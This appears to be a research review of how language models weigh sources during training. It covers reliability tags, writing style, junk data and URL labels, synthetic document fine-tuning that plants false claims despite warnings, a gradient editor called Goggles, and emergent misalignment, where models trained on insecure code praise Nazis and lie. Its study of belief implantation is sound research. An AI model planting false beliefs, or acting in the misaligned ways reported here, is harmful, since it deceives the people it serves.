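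The probes succeeded when the order was alias, tag, name. In that order, the model learns to predict the tag from the alias just before it, which it never has to do in the standard order, where the tag comes first. The tags affected learning in both orders, so the model evidently doesn't need to have the tag readily available when it answers.

This evidence is not conclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also think a modified version of the hypothesis is plausible. The model might always try to retrieve an alias's definition from where it stores definitions with the reliable tag, and get something random if there is none. It could do this without information about the tag. But the probes should still have distinguished a real definition from a random result, and the researchers say it is unclear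 why they did not.

A simpler idea is that the model learns to read one tag as "is" and the other as "is not". In stage two, it would then learn that bgn is Darwin and that qwe is not Curie. The researchers find this a useful way to view the result, but they don't think it would have let anyone predict it, because a model can know what a tag means and still internalise the tagged texts just as much. They also tried skipping stage one and using the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned more from the "is" statements when tested with the naming questions, but not when tested on facts such as the country where a person lived.

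*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as a kind of inference to the best explanation. The model trains on answers that follow from one source's claims and contradict the other's. On this reading, it infers that the first source is reliable because that would explain the answers. This fits the advantage of the reliable tag, but doesn't explain the slight harm from the unreliable definitions or the good results with the new tag.

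### When two sources disagree

Berglund and colleagues found a much clearer preference in an experiment where two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, contradicted each other. Unsigned descriptions of 40 chatbots showed how often each outlet was right, and the test asked about 20 other chatbots. When TechNews had been right 90% of the time, GPT-3 gave TechNews's version in every case.

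Part of the reason may be that this task was easier. The model had two versions of every description and had to produce one, while Pythia had a single definition for each alias and could either use it or guess. A slight preference for one outlet could decide the answer nearly every time, but a slightly weaker association between qwe and Curie would change only some of the answers. Similarly, when the sources are in a prompt, models are better at choosing the more reliable of two documents than at rejecting the only one available.

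The test also only required the model to recall what a chatbot does, for example that it replies in German, not to behave like the chatbot. Berglund and colleagues ran some early experiments in which the model had to act on the more reliable outlet's description, but the results were inconclusive. In their other experiments, GPT-3 could hardly act on a description without training on many paraphrases of it, even when no source contradicted it, which may explain those results.

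It is also less clear that the outlets' records affected learning. GPT-3 trained on the records and the test chatbots' descriptions in the same round, and may have retained both versions. The unsigned descriptions mostly agreed with TechNews, so the model could have learned to expect TechNews's version in text without a source, including the unsigned test questions. The outlets' names may also have influenced the model, since they were ordinary words. When both outlets were equally reliable, the model still chose TechNews 60% of the time, though with so few chatbots this could be chance.

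### Evidence from ordinary text

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the two-tag result on natural text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial datasets, which they list as a limitation of their work. *Out-of-Context Abduction* discusses their result and the one by Berglund and colleagues but does not repeat either experiment. More recent studies of trust in sources, such as Guan's experiment with river forecasts, put the source's track record in the prompt instead of the training data.

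The artificial experiments make the effect easier to produce. Every definition began with one of two tags, each worded the same way every time, and one tag always marked correct definitions while the other always marked wrong ones. Real sources overlap much more in reliability, and the effect shrank as the tags became less informative. Ahdritz and Kleiman also point out that most real text has no source label, so a model has to rely mainly on superficial features of style.

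The largest models today are far larger than any that Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested, which is a reason to expect a stronger effect in practice. It is less clear how batch size would change the effect. Pretraining batches are much bigger than the 256 short texts in the main experiment, but they are also a far smaller share of the training data. The experiments varied batch size and share of the data together, so they don't show which one matters.

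## Which features of ordinary text affect how much a model learns from it?

Texts without a source label still differ in style and in how carefully they are written. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these differences affect which of two conflicting claims a model learns.

The researchers invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study and an employer. They used GPT-4 to help write 50 biography templates in each of several styles. In each comparison, every person had two contradictory sets of facts. Five biographies in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. In the paper's examples, a newspaper text says that Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012, while a novel that opens with "Once upon a time" says she was born in Paris in 1803.

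Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on all the biographies together, then compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain sentences stating each version. The preference score for style A over style B is the percentage of these comparisons that A's version wins:

score(A, B) = 100 × (pairs where P(A's version) > P(B's version)) / (all pairs)

A score of 50 means no preference. The score depends on how often A's version wins, not by how much, so a score of 64 doesn't mean that the model gives A's version a probability of 64%.

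| Comparison (score for the first) | Average | Birth date | Employer | Birthplace | Subject | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 63.9 | 80.1 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| Newspapers over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 52.5 | 58.5 | 53.7 | 61.3 |
| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 62.6 | 57.2 |
| Newspapers over scientific reports | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 55.5 |
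| Social media over novels | 50.2 | 52.9 | 45.8 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 46.2 |
| Good over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 54.0 | 66.3 | 48.1 | 54.4 |

The model favoured formal styles over informal ones and correct spelling over misspelling. Models also preferred newspapers to social media users when Schuster and colleagues named the sources in a prompt. Li and colleagues, by contrast, varied the style only during training and tested both versions in the same plain sentences. Those sentences look more like a newspaper than a novel, so they repeated the test with sentences in the style of a novel. The average for newspapers over novels was 64.8, about the same as before.

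Much of the preference comes from birth dates. If the model discounted a whole text because of its misspellings, all five facts in it should be affected to a similar extent, but the score for the subject of study is about 50. A birth date had 67,200 possible values and every other fact only 100, so dates were probably harder to learn, and a slight difficulty in learning from a text would show up there first. Ornate or misspelled writing may be harder to learn from even if the model has learned nothing about its reliability. When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, with no contradictions, it learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports and ended with higher accuracy, which fits either explanation.

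The preference also varies between models. Pythia-6.9B scored 77.3 for preferring newspapers over social media, while two Chinese models tested in Chinese, Baichuan-7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B, scored 60.1 and 57.2. Pythia had the strongest preference for newspaper style but the weakest for good spelling, at 53.3. Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers grew with model size. This trend gives some reason to expect a stronger preference in today's models, but that is a long extrapolation because all of these models are small and old by current standards.

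### Agreement with other texts

Newspapers and scientific reports tend to agree with the rest of the training data, whereas novels often don't. Li and colleagues suggest that a model picks up on this difference during pretraining and later learns more from texts that have the features of the sources that tend to agree.

Li and colleagues tested this with invented newspapers, which had no history. They divided the newspapers into two groups, A and B, and named one at the start of each sourced biography. For some people, the training data contained one biography from each group, with contradictory facts, plus several unsourced biographies that supported one of the two versions. For the remaining people, it contained only the two contradictory biographies, and they used these people to measure which group's version the model preferred.

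The scores were close to 50 when the unsourced biographies supported both groups equally, and they rose as support for group A increased. When nine texts supported A for every one that supported B, the model's preference for A kept growing until about the tenth pass through the data, so the model needed a lot of repetition to learn which newspapers the other texts agreed with. An ideal predictor would score 100 whenever more texts supported A than B, because A's version would always be the more likely one.

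In a second version, every biography cited the same newspaper, and only the volume number differed. Volumes below 1,000 belonged to group A and those above 1,000 to group B. The preference again followed the support. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can base a preference on comparing numbers, but the numbers above 1,000 also have more digits than those below it, so the model could have used length instead.

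The same method changed the preference for newspapers over novels. With no supporting texts, the fine-tuned model strongly favoured the newspaper version. When the supporting texts agreed equally often with both styles, the preference disappeared, and when nine in ten agreed with the novels, it reversed. The novels were presumably as hard to learn from as before, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the original preference well, though the additional training might have masked the effect of difficulty.

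The model saw all the texts in a single round of training, as in the experiment with GPT-3 and the two news outlets, so it may only have learned that text without a source usually follows group A. The original style comparison avoids this problem because it had no supporting texts, but the difficulty of the writing could also explain its result.

The position of the source also mattered. The model's activations for newspapers in the same group became similar when the newspaper's name came first, but the two groups could not be distinguished this way when the name came at the end. This fits the two-tag experiment, where tags that came after the name had a weaker effect.

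Li and colleagues did not manipulate agreement during pretraining, so they have not shown that it caused the preferences they found. They also warn that results from invented biographies may not hold for real text.

### Junk data and a token for the useful source

A source can also affect learning by taking up training time and room in the model's parameters, even if it doesn't contradict anything. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people and estimating how many bits of knowledge the models stored.

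A fact with n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits to store. A birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16 bits, and a subject with 100 possible values takes 6.6. A whole biography takes about 47.6 bits, excluding the name. A model's capacity ratio is the number of bits it stores divided by its number of parameters. This ratio was about 2 for models that saw each person 1,000 times, usually in different wording, and about 1 for models that saw each person 100 times.

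Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the training text. The junk was biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. The baseline for every row of the table is a model trained without junk, with 100 exposures to each person in the useful biographies.

| Junk in the training data | Times each useful person appeared | Useful knowledge stored |
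|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | About 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | About 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 600 | About 2/3 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | The same |
| 100 million people, with a special token before useful texts | 100 | About 1/2 |
| 100 million people, with a special token before useful texts | 300 | The same |

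The comparison exaggerates the benefit of longer training. A model that saw each person 1,000 times without junk would have stored twice as much as the comparison model, so even after that much training, the model trained with junk had learned less than half of what it could have.

The special token reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Marking all the junk with its own token also worked, though junk on the real web comes from too many sites for a single label. The token therefore only needs to separate the two kinds of text, not signal their quality. Without it, useful and junk biographies look alike. The loss probably occurs because the model then keeps adjusting its parameters to fit people it will hardly ever see again, which interferes with learning about the others.

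Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web domain such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page. They conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in high-quality knowledge and prioritise learning from them. In their data, however, "high-quality" means repeated often enough to learn. The useful biographies and the junk are both randomly invented, so the experiment does not test whether models favour true text. A token would presumably also help a model learn false claims from a site that repeated them hundreds of times.

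The junk data also never contradicts the useful data, because the two describe different people. Forum posts that call Sydney the capital of Australia pose a different problem, since the model is also trained on text that gives the correct answer. The factor of 20 therefore doesn't measure how readily a model learns errors, and the token's success doesn't show that labels prevent a model from learning them.

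### Web addresses in pretraining

Real web pages come with a label, because a crawler records their addresses. Gao and colleagues pretrained a model with web domains, and it learned more efficiently than a standard model. After 160 billion tokens, it averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for the standard model, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but they found gains at four model sizes and on three collections of web text.

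Developers now also use such labels to train large released models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model that uses 11 billion of its parameters at a time, was pretrained on examples that each began with a readable line giving the content type, language, domain and source.

The names of the sites seem to matter less than one might expect. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average was again 56.7%. Short descriptions of each document's topic, written by another model, gave 56.6%, and keeping only the last part of the domain, such as "org", gave 56.2%. The model evidently needs a fairly fine-grained way to tell which documents belong together.

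Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may learn which sources are useful and prioritise them, which would be close to source-conditioned learning. Or the labels may help it organise what it reads without any knowledge of quality. The success of random strings as labels is compatible with both, because a model can learn whether a random string marks reliable text, as Pythia did with the two tags. Deciding between the explanations would require planting false claims on sites with good and bad records, then asking the model about the claims without naming a site, which Gao and colleagues did not do. Their closest evidence is a rise in the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but a standard model trained on more data reached 37.8%, so most of the rise may reflect general improvement.

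*Beyond URLs* tested a label closer to a reliability rating, a score for each document's educational value. When the score was given to the nearest tenth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the results of standard training on 100 billion. When the score was rounded to a whole number, there was no gain. The rounded score had only three levels because the dataset already excluded documents that scored below 3, so the experiment doesn't show that a coarse warning about bad text is useless. Giving the model both the score and the full address sped up early training, but the final results were about the same as with no label.

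A label can help even at the end of a document if the model has to predict it. Putting the rounded quality score after the text raised the average on nine tests from 46.7% to 47.1%, although putting it before the text had not helped. Predicting the score presumably requires the model to detect signs of quality in the writing. The gain in general ability is small, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned less from the low-scoring documents.

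Higuchi and colleagues found with their artificial languages that tags can do harm when a prompt is too short to reveal what kind of text it belongs to. They trained one model with tags that gave only three of the five choices behind each grammar. Even this model continued untagged five-token sequences correctly 7% of the time, far less often than a model trained without tags. With ten tokens, it was correct 88% of the time, slightly better than the other model's 83%. The failure on five-token sequences is explained by a probe of the model's activations, which could identify the grammar no better than chance at that length.

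This may explain part of the difference from the results on web text. Gao and colleagues put five worked examples in most of their test prompts, which gave the model plenty to infer from, and they left out the domains for the last tenth of training. A single short question gives a model much less to infer from. Even a long prompt can mislead it. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that a few sentences in the style of Reddit could make a model continue as if it were on Reddit, and they supply the label through a separate channel that the text can't alter.

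Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, came closer to testing whether labels teach a model which answer belongs to which source. They pretrained models on news articles with and without the web address, country and continent at the top, then asked 1,700 questions whose answers differ between two countries, such as which agency publishes the census. Every prompt in the main comparison named a country. A model counted as switching only if its preference between the two answers moved in the right direction for both countries.

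At one billion parameters, the model trained without labels switched answers on 6.0% of questions, and the model trained with them did so on 7.8%. At three billion, the figures were 21.4% and 24.1%. Pretraining with labels therefore slightly improved source-conditioned answering, but most of the switching came from having the country in the prompt. Model size made a much larger difference than labels. Both answers in each pair are correct somewhere, so the model had no unreliable source to discount.

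### Why larger models tolerate more junk

Before pretraining, developers usually filter out web pages that look worthless. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large enough models did better without the filters. They trained models on 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of that sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually predicted clean text best when trained on the unfiltered sample. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, continued to do better with most of the filters.

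They then added deliberately bad text, either random strings of letters or real web pages with their words in random order. Both kinds made the smallest model worse, and the damage was smaller in larger models.

At 330 million parameters, models trained on ordinary pages plus shuffled ones were better at predicting clean text by the end of training than a model trained on the ordinary pages alone. The one exception, trained on eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, was still improving when training stopped.

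Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad text with parts of the network that don't interact with the parts for good text. They support this with a simplified mathematical model, in which a matrix of limited rank r has to learn several tasks. The rank acts as the capacity. The smallest avoidable error is

excess error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ

Here σ₁ to σᵨ measure the strength of the ρ independent patterns in the combined tasks, from strongest to weakest. A matrix of rank r can capture the r strongest patterns, and the rest remain as error. Once r reaches ρ, the error is zero and the tasks no longer interfere. But the derivation assumes that inputs from different tasks never overlap. It therefore shows that enough capacity removes interference when a model can already tell the sources apart, but not how a model learns to tell them apart.

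The experiments imply that the models predict shuffled and ordinary pages somewhat differently. A model that couldn't tell them apart would have to predict a mixture of the two everywhere, even if it had spare capacity. In support of this, the model trained with shuffled text lost its advantage on the first token of a document, when it can't yet know whether the page is shuffled. However, Mohri and colleagues did not look for separate parts inside the networks, so their explanation of how the models do this remains a conjecture.

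The shuffled pages, though junk, improved the models' predictions, probably because words such as "France" and "Paris" still occurred together. A model can therefore recognise a text as abnormal and still learn from its content, which is useful when the content is true but scrambled and could be harmful when it is false.

This seems at odds with the large losses that Allen-Zhu and Li found, but their junk was much harder to recognise than random strings, which look nothing like English. A junk biography looks exactly like a useful one unless a token marks it. Longer training reduced the damage in both studies. Mohri and colleagues also measured how well models predict text in general, which can improve even if the models store fewer rare facts.

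They expect false claims to be more harmful than junk. In their view, a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. They did not test this, but they describe when a filter would help, by assuming that a model answers according to the training texts most similar to the question:

P(answer | question) = (total similarity of texts giving that answer) / (total similarity of all texts)

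Suppose 70 texts name Canberra as Australia's capital and 30 equally similar texts name Sydney, so the model gives Canberra a probability of 70%. A filter that keeps 10% of the correct texts and 5% of the wrong ones leaves 7 correct texts and an average of 1.5 wrong ones, which raises Canberra to 82%. If the filter keeps 10% of both, Canberra stays at 70% and the model loses 90% of its data. A filter that selects pages only for polish therefore won't correct an error that appears equally often in polished and careless writing.

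Mohri and colleagues argue that such errors are fairly rare on the web. They matched pages to exam questions by keyword and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 refuted it. The other three subjects they report had similar or larger ratios. But these were academic questions with unusual keywords, so the ratios could be quite different for popular misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA.

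## Why do models learn a false claim from a document that says it is false?

When researchers fine-tuned models on false documents with clear warnings, the models mostly learned to repeat the false claims as fact. People who read such a warning usually don't believe what follows. The result matters to developers who can't filter out every false document and might keep some of them, labeled as false.

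These experiments use synthetic document fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many generated documents that all present the same claim as fact. According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), alignment researchers have widely adopted the method, especially to build models with known faults to study.

### Planting a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. In one of these worlds, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another language model then proposed documents that might exist in each world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It wrote them in full and revised them.

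They fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens and cost about $80 per claim to generate. Models usually began to assert a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the claim, but varied documents influenced answers to related questions much more.

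A model might learn to recite a claim without using it. Slocum and colleagues therefore also gave models tasks that depend on the claim but don't mention it. The model trained on the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. The belief rate is the share of responses that fitted the false claim, leaving out those too ambiguous to judge.

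They also tested whether models would keep asserting the claims when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The models kept most of the planted claims, but gave up some that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B seldom changed its position partway through its reasoning, even when told to look for contradictions.

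The model's internal representations of most planted claims also resembled those of true statements. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, and it classified most planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A second probe, trained specifically to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, still detected most of the planted claims, missing mainly those about plausible recent events.

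*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3 8B on false claims also made a probe distinguish true statements from false ones less clearly. Before fine-tuning, the probe gave plainly true statements an average probability of being true of 0.90 and plainly false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. Fine-tuning on each of three false claims reduced this gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems also reduced it, to 0.75, so false content may not be the only cause.

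### Adding a warning

Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A more striking notice, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

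The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference either, whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. In the two-tag experiment, a model did learn less from the source with a bad record, but the training questions had shown it which tag to rely on, and the effect was still small. An effect that small might also be hard to detect after 40,000 documents that all repeat the same claim.

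In 2026, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues studied warnings more closely and named the effect Negation Neglect. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes their findings and replicates the effect in Qwen3-8B. Two of Penman's four test sets come from the earlier study's data. One contains about 10,000 documents that treat it as fact that the singer Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other describes an invented dentist in Portland. Penman also wrote short texts about 24 invented novelists and 50 invented things from different fields, and fine-tuned the model on each of these separately.

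Each document had a warning before it and another after it. One of the warnings states in four sentences that the events never happened and that no reader should treat the text as a real account. After training, Penman asked the model about the claims without showing it the documents or warnings, and another model judged the answers. An answer counted as resisting the claim if it was coherent and treated the content as false. Inventing opening hours for the dentist counted as accepting the claim, even if the answer never stated that he exists.

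The table shows the share of answers that resisted the claim.

| Training documents | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without warnings | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| With warnings | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

On average, models trained with warnings called the content fictional about 9% of the time, compared with 15% for those trained without. The difference comes from the dentist, where the score without warnings varied a lot with document order, so it doesn't show that warnings make things worse. On the mixed subjects, the warnings slightly improved the result.

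The Sheeran result may differ from the finding that warnings help against implausible claims because an absurd sports result conflicts with less of a model's knowledge than a new law of gravity does. The two experiments also used models of very different sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The effect extends to behaviour as well as facts. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour labelled as forbidden adopted the behaviour almost as often as a model fine-tuned on unlabelled examples.

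### The same warning in a prompt

Models interpret such warnings correctly when they appear in a prompt. When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and recognised that the documents were false. Penman prompted the original Qwen3-8B with a statement that the material was fictional, followed by the material. The model answered questions about the content while pointing out that none of it was real.

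In the earlier tests where models repeated fan fiction, they had to infer whether the source was reliable, but here the text comes with an explicit notice that it is false.

When a document warns that an article is fake, the training loss still rewards the model for predicting the article's text, even if the model fully understands the warning. When a user later asks about the claim, the warning is no longer in the context. Slocum and colleagues don't know whether models fail to consider the warning during training, or consider it but store the claim as true anyway.

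A model also holds to a claim more firmly after training on it than when the claim is only in its prompt. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in the system prompt, the model used it in practical tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. After training on the documents, the model usually defended the claim.

### Is the warning too short?

Penman suggests that the warning may have little effect because it is so much shorter than the document. The training loss adds up over the tokens:

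loss = loss on the warning + loss on the document, given the warning

Penman guesses that if a document has several times as many tokens as its warning, the document will usually cause most of the change to the parameters, but did not vary the length of the warnings.

Slocum and colleagues compared warnings of different lengths and found that warnings of several sentences worked no better than a single sentence. This counts against the explanation, although they did not test warnings as long as the documents.

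A longer warning might not help, even in principle. It would train the model more on predicting warnings, but neither part of the loss measures what the model answers when there is no warning.

### Does the training data give the model a reason to use the warning?

If every document about Sheeran's victory carries a warning, a model that asserts the victory only after a warning fits the data no better than one that always asserts it. The ordinary text that Penman mixed in doesn't change this, because it isn't about the race.

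The content of the unmarked texts matters, as part of the standard method used by Slocum and colleagues shows. They put a short tag at the start of every planted document, excluded the tag from the training loss, and left the web pages untagged. Together, the tag and the web pages made the fine-tuned models much less likely to bring up the planted claim in conversations that had little to do with it, but the models still gave the false answer when asked about the subject without the tag. They had evidently learned from the web pages when not to bring up the subject, but those pages contained no correct answers to compete with the false ones.

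Sutradhar and Roger made a belief depend on a tag by adding untagged questions with the original model's answers and keeping the training steps small. A similar test for warnings would add unmarked articles that name the real winner of the race. The lack of contrast is well supported in theory as an explanation, but Penman didn't try this test, so the evidence for it here is only indirect.

This explanation is also incomplete. A model that always asserts the claim fits the data as well as one that takes the warning into account, so something else must explain why training produces the first kind of model so much more often.

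### Does training favour treating claims as true?

Training can have an inductive bias, meaning that it favours one solution over another that fits the data equally well. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found a bias towards representing the claims as true. They also found a solution consistent with the warning, but it is unstable, so further fine-tuning eventually moves the model away from it.

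Penman did not test either finding separately, but the replication shows how the Sheeran model changed during training. Tested every five steps, the model gave fairly neutral answers at first and gradually came to accept the claim, even though every planted document had warnings. These measurements can't confirm the instability, because they would look much the same whether the model found a solution that respects the warnings and then left it, or never found one.

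The source of the bias is also unclear. A model may already have a well-developed way of storing facts, which the documents fit easily because they are written like ordinary factual texts. An experiment by Slocum and colleagues is compatible with this explanation. They fine-tuned a model on conversations in which the system prompt described the false claim, stated that it was false and told the model to pretend that it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim.

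The researchers think that the training mostly changed a part of the network that handles role play and didn't change its ordinary answers, but they didn't examine the network to check. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents, where it completely prevented belief only in claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A warning may therefore need to change what the model is doing when it produces the text, rather than just describe the text, but this is also conjecture.

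### Denying the claim in the same sentence

A document can also deny a claim directly, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres." The model learns to predict this denial, so training should make it more probable. If a document instead states that he won and separately warns that the claim is false, training still makes the statement that he won more probable.

This gives some reason to expect better results, but the replication doesn't test it. The data from Mayne and colleagues includes versions with negations inside the documents, but Penman reports results only for warnings before and after them.

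The closest evidence is a test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which the choice between "is" and "is not" made a difference only when the questions asked for a name. This suggests that a denial in the same sentence may not always stop a model from learning the claim, though the model was small and the aliases were meaningless strings.

### Why models know that Hogwarts is fictional

Models can learn that something is fictional, since the models that Sutradhar and Roger trained on false documents still recognised Hogwarts as fiction. This may seem odd if models ignore warnings in their training data.

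But models can learn that Hogwarts is fictional without a label on the novels, because the web is full of reviews, interviews, encyclopedia articles and film news that treat it as an author's invention. To predict these texts well, a model has to represent Hogwarts as fictional. The texts also provide a contrast with the novels, because they discuss Hogwarts from outside the story. The warning experiments lack this contrast, since the model has only the planted documents and their warnings to learn from about the invented dentist.

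The results fit this account. Warnings made no difference for the invented novelists, about whom the model had no other information. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, warnings helped mainly where the model already had a lot of information that contradicted the claim. A direct test would add reviews or articles that discuss the planted material as fiction without repeating the warning, but neither study did this.

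### Copying the answers of a warned model

Because models understand warnings in a prompt, a researcher can use a prompted model to train an unprompted one. This is called in-context distillation. Penman gave Qwen3-8B the planted material, a statement that it was fictional and questions about it, and recorded the answers. Another copy of the model then trained on the planted documents without any warnings. At the same time, it learned to give the recorded answers to the questions alone, with nothing else in the prompt:

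loss = loss on the documents + β × difference from the warned model's answers

The difference is zero when both models assign the same probabilities to every token of an answer, and β determines its weight. β values of 0.5, 1 and 2 worked about equally well.

The trained model resisted the claim in 95% of its answers about Sheeran (90% according to an appendix) and in all of its answers about the dentist. This also fits the explanation based on contrast. The documents still present the claim as fact, but the training now includes questions that carry no warning, with answers that treat the claim as fiction.

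The method is laborious because every new claim needs its own questions and answers. Penman estimated that the 74 novelists and mixed subjects would have needed about 1,000 questions, and did not run the test. A developer would also have to know what each false document claims before training on it, which would be difficult for a large collection of web pages.

### Editing the gradient

Penman developed a second method, called Goggles, to avoid writing questions for every claim. It leaves the documents unmarked and changes the update that the model makes after each one. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, a common technique that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. A small network, the editor, adds a correction to the gradient for these parameters:

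edited gradient = gradient from the document + correction

The editor calculates the correction from the model's activations, the original gradient and the current effect of the added parameters. It operates only during training, so the finished model runs like any other model fine-tuned with LoRA.

The editor has to learn which corrections make a model treat new material as fictional. Penman fine-tuned many temporary models on planted documents while the editor was active, then compared their answers with those of a warned model. Penman then trained the editor to reduce the difference while keeping the temporary models' answers to unrelated questions close to the original model's. The training data included about 40,000 documents on 4,000 subjects, none of which appeared in the tests.

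Penman trained two editors. One imitated a model that had been told the material was fictional. The other imitated a model that had been told in its prompt that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the material to test whether models absorb false claims. The table shows the share of answers that resisted the claim.

| Method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
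| Documents with warnings | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| In-context distillation | 0.95 | 1.00 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Editor for "fictional" | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Editor for "planted by Redwood" | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Penman's summary reports that models trained with Goggles flag the content as fictional about 91% of the time. This figure appears to combine both editors, since the table's averages are 88% for the "fictional" editor and 95% for the other. The original Qwen3-8B judged the answers for the novelists and mixed subjects, which is a weaker check than the larger model used for the other two sets.

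With the Redwood editor, the models also learned where the claims supposedly came from. When they rejected a claim about the dentist, they named Redwood as the source in 79% of answers. For Sheeran, where fewer questions mentioned the planted claim, they did so in 10%. They never named Redwood when answering neutral questions. None of the documents mentioned Redwood, so the models must have learned this from the edited gradients.

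The edited models did about as well as the original on two general tests, but the editing produced unusually large changes along a single direction in the added parameters. One measure of the changes' largest effect on an input averaged 43, compared with 3.5 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents. When Penman capped this measure at 3.35, the models still resisted the claim in 98% of answers about Sheeran and 78% about the dentist. So, by this measure, a model doesn't need larger changes to treat a planted claim as fictional than to treat it as true. The size of the required change therefore doesn't seem to explain why ordinary training fails to make models treat the claim as fictional.

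Training one editor took about 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each editor works for only one model, one LoRA set-up and one description of the source, but it can then process new documents without any further questions or answers. Distillation is probably simpler for a few claims, and it did at least as well as the "fictional" editor on both sets where Penman compared them. The editor makes more sense for a large collection of false documents, although someone still has to decide which documents it should process.

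Penman has tested Goggles only on LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model. Goggles also stops working if the later fine-tuning uses smaller steps than the editor was trained with. The models resisted the Sheeran and dentist claims through all 656 training steps, but the editor was active for every planted document. It is unclear whether they would still resist after further training on the same claims without the editor.

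## Does a prompt that asks for the fault keep the fault out of other contexts?

Warnings in false documents mostly fail to stop a model trained on them from repeating their claims. A training prompt that asks for a fault is often better at keeping that fault out of other contexts. Researchers developed this method largely to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example also behaves badly on unrelated questions.

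Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the problem in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The users in the training data hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting models praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The models also became less truthful on TruthfulQA, scoring 47.4%.

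Training on wrong advice has a similar effect. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, cite studies by OpenAI and others in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports made models broadly misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found some misalignment in GPT-4.1 even after fine-tuning it on harmless examples of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

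Betley's team also ran a control in which the user said the insecure code was for educational purposes. Models trained on this version did not show misalignment on the standard test, in which they answer eight open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and another model grades the answers. The stated reason for the request changed what the models learned from insecure code.

### Spanish in capital letters

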